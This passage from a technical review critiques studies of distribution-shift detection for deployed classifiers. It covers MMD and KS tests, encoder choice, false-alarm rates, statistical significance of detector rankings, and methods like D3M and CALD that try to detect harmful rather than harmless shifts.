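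A conference reviewer asked whether these encoders might fail to record some attributes. Roschewitz and colleagues answered that all of these encoders beat the supervised ones on every covariate shift they tried, but this does not rule out the problem for other shifts. SimCLR usually trains on copies of each image with altered crops and colours, and the network learns to ignore such changes. A shift in brightness or colour may therefore be harder to detect with these features than a shift in anatomy.

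An untrained autoencoder gave the best results under MMD in 2019, but the random encoder's poor result here shows that this finding does not extend to every kind of shift. The 2019 shifts were mostly strong pixel changes, such as noise, which alter even the responses of random filters. Differences between scanners are subtler, and on mammograms every trained encoder detected them better than the random one.

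The choice of encoder probably also explains why Kore and colleagues needed so many X-rays to detect a shift. They added men to the test sample in steps and ran MMD on autoencoder features and class outputs together. With 500 images in each sample, the p-value never fell below 0.1. With 4,000, it fell below 0.05 once the extra men made up 40% of the test sample. If about half the original patients were men, the extra men raised the share of men by about 20 percentage points, close to the 19-point change that the self-supervised encoders detected.

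The amount of data was similar too. Two samples of 500 have an effective size of 250, compared with 222 for the 250 test images and 2,000 reference images of Roschewitz and colleagues. An autoencoder learns to rebuild an image's pixels. Kore and colleagues averaged its 4 × 4 grid of features into one list of 512 numbers, which discards each feature's position. The comparison is rough because the X-rays came from different hospitals and Kore and colleagues reported p-values instead of detection rates.

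Their other results need a similar conversion before one can compare them. An "increase of 5%" in that study means that 5% of the test sample comes from the chosen group and the rest is an ordinary sample. The actual change in the group's share is smaller, especially for a group that is already large:

| Added group | Usual share | Addition that the combined features detected | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
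| Aged 18–35 | 6% | 5% | 4.7 points |
| Aged 65 and over | 62% | 30% | 11.4 points |
| Inpatients | 57% | 30% | 12.9 points |

Young patients seem six times as easy to detect as old ones. The change in share differs only by a factor of 2.4, so the rest of the difference presumably comes from how the images look. Kore and colleagues had expected rare groups to be easier to detect and were puzzled that outpatients, at 19% of the total, were harder to detect than inpatients. Inpatient X-rays often come from portable bedside machines, which could make them more distinctive.

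Nobody has yet compared a well-trained domain classifier with MMD on self-supervised features using the same medical images. Roschewitz and colleagues left domain classifiers out because a new one must be trained for each new test sample. This makes MMD on self-supervised features more convenient for daily monitoring, but a domain classifier may still be more sensitive to a subtle shift when many new images are available.

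### Running both tests at once

Since outputs and features fail on different shifts, Roschewitz and colleagues combined them. Their detector, "Duo", runs KS on each of the C class outputs and MMD on self-supervised features. This gives C + 1 p-values, and the detector raises an alarm if the smallest is below 0.05/(C + 1). On PadChest with 1,000 test images, it detected nearly 100% of the shifts on average, compared with 88% for the features alone and 60% for the outputs alone.

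Adding the extra test only slightly reduces the power of each KS test. With two classes, the threshold for each KS test falls from 0.025 to 0.017, so by the large-sample formula the test needs about 9% more images. With four classes it needs about 4% more. The kernel test loses somewhat more power, because its threshold would otherwise be 0.05. A reviewer objected that one of the single detectors beats the combination in several settings, which is expected when only one of the two responds to the shift. The claim is that the combination is best on average over shifts, which is what matters to a user who does not know what will change.

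For models with two classes, the correction is stricter than necessary. The two probabilities add up to one, so the two KS tests always give the same result. Dividing the significance level by two instead of three would keep the false-alarm rate within 5% and recover part of the loss.

Kore and colleagues instead joined the autoencoder features and the class outputs into one list and ran a single MMD test on it. This avoids the correction, but unlike with separate tests, the result depends on how much each part contributes to the distance between two images. If every number were standardized separately, the 14 class outputs would contribute less than 3% of the squared distance, because there are 512 autoencoder features.

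In runs without a shift, the detectors of Roschewitz and colleagues mostly raised false alarms at about the expected rate of 5%. But on mammograms, the rate was higher for the KS test on the outputs, and therefore also for the combined detector. The team attributes this to chance differences between small samples of a dataset with very unequal classes. This doesn't fully explain the higher rate, because a valid p-value already allows for chance differences.

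A more likely cause is that the four images of an exam resemble each other. The standard KS formula treats all images as independent, whereas the kernel test shuffled whole exams and kept its normal false-alarm rate. Even a correlation of 0.1 between images of the same exam would raise the KS test's false-alarm rate for each of the four classes from 1.25% to about 4%. Breast density predictions are probably much more strongly correlated than that, which should produce more than a slight excess of false alarms, so this explanation is also uncertain. Shuffling whole exams for the KS test would settle the question and correct the error.

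The two tests together can also indicate what kind of shift has occurred. This matters for the remedy, since recalibrating a model's outputs can correct for a change in prevalence but may do harm after a change of scanner. Once the combined detector has raised an alarm, the procedure of Roschewitz and colleagues has three steps:

1. Estimate the new class frequencies from the model's outputs, and resample the reference images to match them.
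2. Repeat MMD on the features. If the difference is no longer significant, the procedure reports a prevalence shift.
3. If it is still significant, repeat KS on the outputs. If KS found a difference before the resampling and finds none after it, the procedure reports a mixture of prevalence and covariate shift. Otherwise it reports a covariate shift alone.

With 1,000 test images, it identified prevalence shifts correctly in 95% of runs and mixed shifts in 85%. For scanner and similar acquisition shifts, it averaged 89% with 500 images, or 250 exams for mammograms.

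The second step treats a non-significant result as evidence that no other change is present. If the test sample is small, MMD may miss a real scanner effect, and the procedure will attribute the shift to prevalence alone. In the first step, the method for estimating the class frequencies assumes label shift, so a new scanner that makes a model predict disease more often could be mistaken for a rise in prevalence. Resampling might then remove the difference in the outputs, and the procedure would classify the shift as mixed although only the scanner had changed.

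### Scanner changes with and without harm

More sensitive features also detect more changes that do not affect the model's performance. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) compared tissue images from two new hospitals with reference images from three others. Each new hospital used a different scanner. On the model's embeddings, MMD was about 25 times its normal value for both hospitals, and a simple domain classifier easily recognised the new images.

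The model's AUROC for finding tumours fell by about 0.25 at one hospital and rose slightly at the other. By one of the four measures, the Mahalanobis distance, the shift was larger at the second hospital, at about 270 times the normal value compared with 130 times at the first. The size of the feature shift therefore did not predict the loss in AUROC.

The model's confidence did distinguish the two hospitals. Guan and Zhou averaged 2|p − 0.5| over all images, where p is the predicted probability of a tumour. This average fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at the hospital where the model did worse and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 at the other. They drew 20 batches from each hospital, but batches from the same hospital share its scanner and staining, so there are effectively only two cases. A model can also become confidently wrong, and the problem would then not be detectable from its average confidence.

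Kore and colleagues studied a natural shift, the first wave of COVID-19, that average performance did not reveal. They compared 500 X-rays from one period with 500 from an earlier reference period and moved both periods forward through 2020. The combined features showed a shift when the wave began and another when it ended, each with some delay. The classifier's AUROC, averaged over 14 findings, barely changed. Because the reference period also moved, an alarm in this design marks a change between the two periods and stops once both lie within the pandemic. To keep detecting the difference, a monitor needs a fixed reference sample, like the pre-pandemic patient records Subasri and colleagues used.

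Badea and colleagues measured how well different signals predict a classifier's loss in performance. They fitted a simple relation between each signal and the loss on nine kinds of image alteration, then used it to predict the loss on the tenth kind in another classifier. The change in the average predicted probabilities best predicted the worsening of the Brier score, which is the squared error of those probabilities. Its prediction error was 46% of the error from always guessing the average loss. MMD on the features had detected nearly every alteration, but it predicted the loss slightly worse than guessing the average did, with 111% of that error.

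For the loss in AUROC, the order of the methods reversed. Using MMD on the features gave 57% of the error from guessing, while using the change in average probabilities gave 163%. AUROC depends only on how the model ranks the patients, so an alteration that raises all probabilities together can worsen the Brier score without changing AUROC.

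## Checking whether a ranking can be trusted

A lead of a few percentage points in a published table may come from chance, the choice of shifts, a loose alarm threshold or extra data for one of the detectors. Readers can often tell which from the printed numbers.

### How many runs stand behind a lead

A detection rate of 50% from 30 runs has a 95% confidence interval of about 33% to 67%. The 2019 tables have only 30 runs for each type of shift, so many differences between types or between pairs are too small to interpret.

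The averages over all ten types rest on 300 runs. For two independent rates a and b from N runs each, the standard error of the difference is

√( (a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)) / N )

With 100 images, Rabanser and colleagues report a detection rate of 47% for class outputs with KS and 43% for the untrained autoencoder with MMD. The standard error of the difference is 4.1 points, so the lead is within noise. With 1,000 images, the rates are 70% and 61%. This lead is 2.3 standard errors, and a gap that large would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

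Recomputing the averages is also useful. At 100 images, the printed rates by type average 49% and 39%, so the lead is ten points, or 2.5 standard errors, instead of four points. Whether class outputs lead at this size therefore depends on which of the two tables is right, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

The formula assumes independent runs, but the runs in the 2019 design share images. Each random split of a dataset serves all ten shift types and all three affected fractions. If a split happens to put slightly unusual images in the test sample, detection becomes easier in all 30 of its runs. With a correlation of ρ between runs on the same split, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

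1 + (30 − 1)ρ

Even a correlation of 0.05 makes this factor 2.45, and the 300 runs then carry as much information as about 120 independent ones.

On the other hand, some shifts are so easy or so hard to detect that nearly every run gives the same result, which makes the average steadier than the formula assumes. Using separate rates for each shift type lowers the standard error at 1,000 images from 3.9 to 2.9 points. This smaller error applies only to a repeat with the same ten shifts, and it does not show how the detectors would do on a different shift.

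A paired analysis would use the data better. If both detectors run on the same images, an unusual split affects both, and much of its effect cancels out of the difference. One counts only the runs in which exactly one of them raises an alarm. The rates of 47% and 43% correspond to 141 and 129 detections, a difference of 12 runs:

| Runs in which the detectors disagree | Only the first detects | Only the second detects | Chance of a split at least this uneven |
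|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 1% |
| 150 | 81 | 69 | 37% |

The same four-point lead can thus be convincing or meaningless, and a reader cannot tell which from the 2019 tables because they give only totals. Even in a paired analysis, runs on the same split are not independent, so it is safer to average the differences within each split and compare those averages.

Small differences can come from the implementation as well as from chance. When Pullu and colleagues reran three of the 2019 pairs, the rates they got differed from the published ones by 3 to 5 points on average, so a lead of that size may disappear in a new implementation.

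### Which shifts make up the average

A plain mean over ten shift types weights each type at 10%, regardless of which shifts a user expects. The next table shows the 2019 averages at 1,000 images, recomputed for different selections of shift types.

| Types in the average | Class outputs + KS | Untrained autoencoder + MMD | Lead of class outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 70% | 61% | 9 points |
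| All except adversarial | 69% | 64% | 5 points |
| The seven without noise | 83% | 68% | 15 points |
| The three strengths of noise | 40% | 46% | −6 points |

The order reverses on noise alone, but this reversal is uncertain because each rate comes from only 90 runs and the standard error of the difference is 5 to 7 percentage points. The result for the other seven shift types is much more certain.

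A user can also ask how far the mix would have to change before the ranking does. If w is the weight on noise, the two averages are equal when

40w + 83(1 − w) = 46w + 68(1 − w)

With unrounded rates this gives w = 0.72, so noise, which makes up 30% of the 2019 mix, would have to make up 72% for the autoencoder to tie. A user who expects varied shifts can therefore rely on the order if the separate rates are accurate, but a user who mainly expects a failing sensor should not.

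Another good check is to leave out one type of shift at a time. The adversarial images supply half of the nine-point lead. They are also the least trustworthy evidence for it, because the attack may have targeted the classifier whose outputs the detector monitors. Without them, the lead is five points, which is less than two standard errors with either method of computing the standard error.

### Runs without a shift

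If a detector raises no alarm in ten clean runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be 26%, since a detector with that rate would raise no alarm in ten runs about 5% of the time. It takes 29 clean runs without an alarm to rule out a rate of 10% with the same confidence, and 59 to rule out 5%.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* correctly reports the uncertainty in a false-alarm rate. One of its tests raised no alarm in 40 clean streams of text. The paper gives an upper bound of 8.8% on the false-alarm rate and notes that 40 streams are too few to distinguish a rate of 5% from zero.

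Rabanser and colleagues write that they included the no-shift case to check for false positives, but they report no false-positive rates. Their supplement plots p-values for random splits of four image collections next to the official splits. Two of these collections, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and SVHN (house numbers), do not appear in the main comparison. The plots can reveal a detector that always rejects, but not one that rejects twice as often as it should. The code is public, so several hundred no-shift runs for each pair of representation and test would be easy to add. Using 200 draws per setting, as Roschewitz and colleagues did on medical images, would be enough to estimate a 5% rate to within about three percentage points.

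Excess false alarms can change a ranking considerably. Suppose a detector's score is normally distributed with the same spread in clean and shifted runs, and its threshold gives 15% false alarms and 60% detections. At a threshold that gives 5% false alarms, the same detector would find only 36% of the shifts. This problem occurs in published work, where per-dimension KS alarmed on every Trendyol batch and KS on class outputs raised too many alarms on clean mammograms.

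Chance in these experiments is a 5% detection rate, because every run contains a shift and a test that ignored the data would still reject in 5% of them. Rabanser and colleagues instead underline detection rates above 50% and call them better than chance, a threshold that would suit a detector sorting an equal mix of shifted and clean samples. With 30 runs, five detections (17%) are enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. They don't underline the 40% rate for missing zeros at 1,000 images, although a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would reach 12 detections in 30 runs only about once in 100 million attempts.

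### False alarms over a month

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate that runs once a day on independent data has a 79% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 30 days. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated such months on Adult Income, a table of census records with 14 input columns. Singh simulated five months at each of ten batch sizes from 50 to 500 rows.

The worst detector was the population stability index (PSI), which is common in credit scoring. It divides a column into bins and compares the shares pᵢ and qᵢ of the two samples in each bin:

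PSI = Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ) · ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Singh used ten bins and the usual threshold of 0.2. PSI raised an alarm on all 30 clean days with batches of 50 rows, on 29 with 100, on about 12 with 150 and on fewer than 2 with 200. With ten bins and a large reference sample, chance alone gives an average PSI of roughly 9/n for n new rows. For 50 rows that is 0.18, which is close to the threshold even without a shift. Only one of the 14 columns has to exceed the threshold to set off the alarm.

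The false-alarm counts for Singh's other detectors look unusually low. According to the article's text, the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced them, but the printed counts with and without it are identical at every batch size. MMD raised 9 false alarms in the 1,500 clean days, when about 75 would be expected at the standard 5% level and about 10 at the corrected threshold of 0.007. The most likely explanation is that both sets of counts come from runs with the corrected threshold.

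A stricter threshold can also affect the ranking, because it puts MMD at a disadvantage if KS did not face the same one. When Singh shifted one column, age, by up to 20 years, KS detected up to 90% of the affected days and MMD almost none. The threshold probably explains little of this gap, because KS shows the same pattern of identical counts.

The scale of the columns is a more promising explanation. The table also contains a census weight that runs into the hundreds of thousands, and Singh does not mention rescaling in describing the preprocessing. Without rescaling, the weight would dominate the distance between two people, and a 20-year change in age would hardly alter any kernel value. KS tests each column separately, so scale does not affect it. Rerunning MMD on standardized columns would show how much of the difference comes from the test itself.

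### Equal conditions

Singh's MMD test used only 2,000 reference rows, but this cap is not a serious handicap. With 200 new rows, the test's effective sample size is 200 × 2,000 / 2,200, or about 182, and an unlimited reference sample would raise that only to 200. The same calculation is worth doing for any comparison with reference samples of different sizes.

Unequal training data, as in the 2022 rerun by Kübler and colleagues, is harder to correct for.

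Whether a ranking can be trusted also depends on which methods it compares. The study by Rabanser and colleagues appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2019, and two objections from its reviews still apply. One reviewer objected that the study had averaged results on MNIST with results on CIFAR-10. The team replied that it wanted to know whether any method consistently beat the others, but a pooled average can't show that.

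The same reviewer asked for comparisons with methods outside two-sample testing. The team answered that tests on the raw inputs and the domain classifier already served as standard baselines. The NeurIPS (2019) meta-review called the missing comparison the main point against acceptance, but the paper was accepted without it, and the published comparison includes only two-sample tests. Another reviewer noted that the study covered only images and no data streams. The team promised results for other kernel widths, but the published description gives only one width, the median distance.

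A later comparison suggests that the missing baselines could have changed the ranking. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested 15 existing detectors on batches of 128 inputs from 14 datasets. On the seven shifts that clearly lowered the model's accuracy, the model's top class probability detected an average of 95% of shifted batches, while a shift test on all the class probabilities detected 88%. This result shows that the comparison should include a score like the top class probability, but most of the lead comes from one dataset of online comments, so the simpler score may not be better in general.

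Tuning can favour a new method too. Nguyen and colleagues chose their detector's learning rate separately for each dataset, using data they knew to be shifted, which a hospital waiting for an unknown shift would not have. They acknowledge that their guarantee on false alarms does not cover this procedure, and report that a fixed learning rate gave similar detection on average. The fixed-rate results are therefore the ones to compare with other methods.

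### Real shifts that do no harm

Even a fair and precise ranking of shift detectors may not show which ones detect the shifts that reduce a model's accuracy. In the COIL-100 experiment, the tests of Rabanser and colleagues correctly detected the new viewing angles, but the classifier was as accurate as before, so taking it out of service after the alarm would have had no benefit.

The sixes in MNIST's official training and test images differ with a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, mostly because the samples are large. MNIST has 5,918 training sixes and 958 test sixes, and if the test used all of them, the largest gap on any pixel was about 0.12. With 100 test sixes, the same gap would give a p-value of about 0.13. Rabanser and colleagues found this shift harmless to the classifier.

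The reason why size and harm can differ is simple. Suppose each input has one correct label that does not change, and let M be the set of inputs that the model gets wrong. The change in its error rate is

∫_M (q(x) − p(x)) dx

Only inputs moving into or out of M affect this integral. A shift can rearrange all the other inputs without changing the error rate, and a small shift can be very harmful if it moves inputs into M. Finding M requires labels. Nguyen and colleagues use this argument to show that no monitor based on the model's features alone can track harm perfectly.

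Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure a shift's harm with a few labels. Their domain classifier picks out the images that most clearly belong to the new data, a person labels them, and the researchers compare the model's accuracy on them with its normal accuracy. They report that this needs a hundredth to a thousandth as many labels as labelling the whole sample.

The method measures accuracy on the most unusual images, where it may be much lower than overall. If 10% of images are altered and the model gets 60% of those and 98% of the rest right, the measured accuracy may be 60% when the true accuracy is 94%. One conference reviewer called this part of the study preliminary and considered it a strong assumption that labels for such images would be available.

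### Tests for harmful shift

Some newer methods test whether a shift is harmful. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tracks the model's expected loss over time and compares it with the loss under normal conditions. Only an excessive rise counts as a harmful shift, so a new camera angle that leaves the loss unchanged should not cause an alarm.

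*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* introduces D3M, which uses disagreement between predictions as a substitute for labels. The last layer of the model is Bayesian, which means that it gives a distribution of possible outputs instead of a single output. The method has three steps:

1. Draw many alternative sets of predictions for a batch and record the largest share of inputs on which any set contradicts the model.
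2. Repeat this on many normal batches to learn how large the share becomes by chance.
3. Raise an alarm if the share in a new batch exceeds a high quantile of the normal values.

The alternatives' predictions should differ from the model's more often where the model is unreliable. The next table gives detection rates in percent for three shifts known to reduce accuracy: heart patients from other hospitals, the newer photographs of CIFAR-10.1, and tissue slides from other hospitals. The columns give the number of new inputs. Detectron is an earlier method that trains models to match the original model's predictions on the training data but differ from them on the new inputs.

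| Detector | Heart: 10 | 20 | 50 | CIFAR-10.1: 10 | 20 | 50 | Slides: 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class outputs (BBSD) | 13 | 22 | 46 | 7 | 5 | 12 | 16 | 38 | 87 |
| Domain classifier | 15 | 51 | 98 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 | 59 | 59 |
| Deep-kernel MMD | 9 | 12 | 27 | 24 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 62 | 69 |
| Detectron | 24 | 57 | 82 | 37 | 54 | 83 | 97 | 100 | 96 |
| D3M | 38 | 25 | 69 | 40 | 45 | 74 | 89 | 93 | 99 |

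The significance level is 10%, so class outputs and the domain classifier did no better than chance on CIFAR-10.1. The deep kernel's 24% detection rate with 10 photographs is also doubtful, because the rate falls to 5% with 50, and more data should not make a real shift harder to detect. Both disagreement methods did much better on this shift, but on the heart data with 50 patients, an ordinary domain classifier detected 98% of the shifts and D3M detected only 69%.

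D3M's results vary widely between runs. The 69% is an average over ten random seeds with a standard deviation of 33 points, which gives a standard error of about 10 points. The much smaller margins printed for the older methods match the standard error of a rate from 100 trials, so they probably measure something different and should not be compared directly with D3M's standard deviation.

Such a method also should not raise an alarm when a shift is harmless. The D3M team trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then tested it on later half-year periods. The model's performance hardly changed, and D3M raised fewer alarms than the shift detectors. When the team trained on adults aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test sample, performance fell clearly and all the methods detected the change.

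### Harmful and harmless shifts in one comparison

CALD, a detector by Nguyen and colleagues, also relies on disagreement. It monitors prior-fitted networks, which take labelled example rows as input along with the new rows and make predictions without training on that table. CALD briefly retrains the last part of the network to contradict its original predictions on the new batch while staying correct on a set of labelled normal rows. These aims conflict when the batch is normal, which keeps the loss on the labelled rows high. The conflict is weaker when the batch has shifted and the loss falls, so CALD flags a batch as shifted when this loss is unusually low.

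Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD with two networks, TabPFN and TabICL, on seven harmful and seven harmless shifts. The table shows their average results for CALD and four of the existing detectors. A good detector has high values in every column.

| Detector | Alarm on harmful shifts | Silence on harmless shifts | Silence on harmless shifts, without Adult Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% | 50% |
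| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% | 38% |
| Top class probability | 95% | 45% | 52% |
| Class outputs (BBSD) | 88% | 47% | 55% |
| MMD | 94% | 17% | 20% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 65% | 61% | 60% |

MMD detects nearly every harmful shift, but it also raises an alarm on most harmless ones. CALD with TabICL has the best balance in this selection, but its advantage over the top class probability comes entirely from Adult Income, where accuracy rose by 9.4 points after the shift. The top class probability always raised an alarm there, while CALD never did. On the other six harmless shifts, the top class probability raised slightly fewer false alarms than CALD.

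The division of shifts into harmful and harmless also depends on the number of inputs used to set the threshold. Nguyen and colleagues call a shift harmful if accuracy drops by more than 4.8 points, the margin that their statistical bound gives for 1,280 inputs. With 1,600 inputs, the margin would be 4.3 points, and two of the seven "harmless" shifts, with drops of 4.4 and 4.5 points, would count as harmful. On one of these two, a collection of celebrity photographs, CALD with TabICL raised no alarm for 97% of batches. This is counted as a success in the table, but would be a failure under the lower threshold.

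In a controlled experiment on artificial data, CALD stayed near chance for a harmless shift of 0.7 standard deviations but raised alarms for harmless shifts of 2.1 and 7.1. The mathematical guarantee that its loss falls after a shift covers only extreme shifts, and none of the ten datasets the team checked met the guarantee's condition. The evidence that CALD responds to harm from ordinary shifts is therefore experimental.

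Results for the same detector can also differ widely between studies. On CIFAR-10.1, the detector using class outputs caught 12% of shifts in the D3M comparison, with 50 photographs and a 10% significance level. It caught 89% in the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, with 128 photographs and a stricter 5% level. The larger batch helps, but the studies also used different models and ways of setting the threshold. A detection rate from one study is therefore a poor guide to the rate under the other's setup, even when the shift and the detector have the same names.
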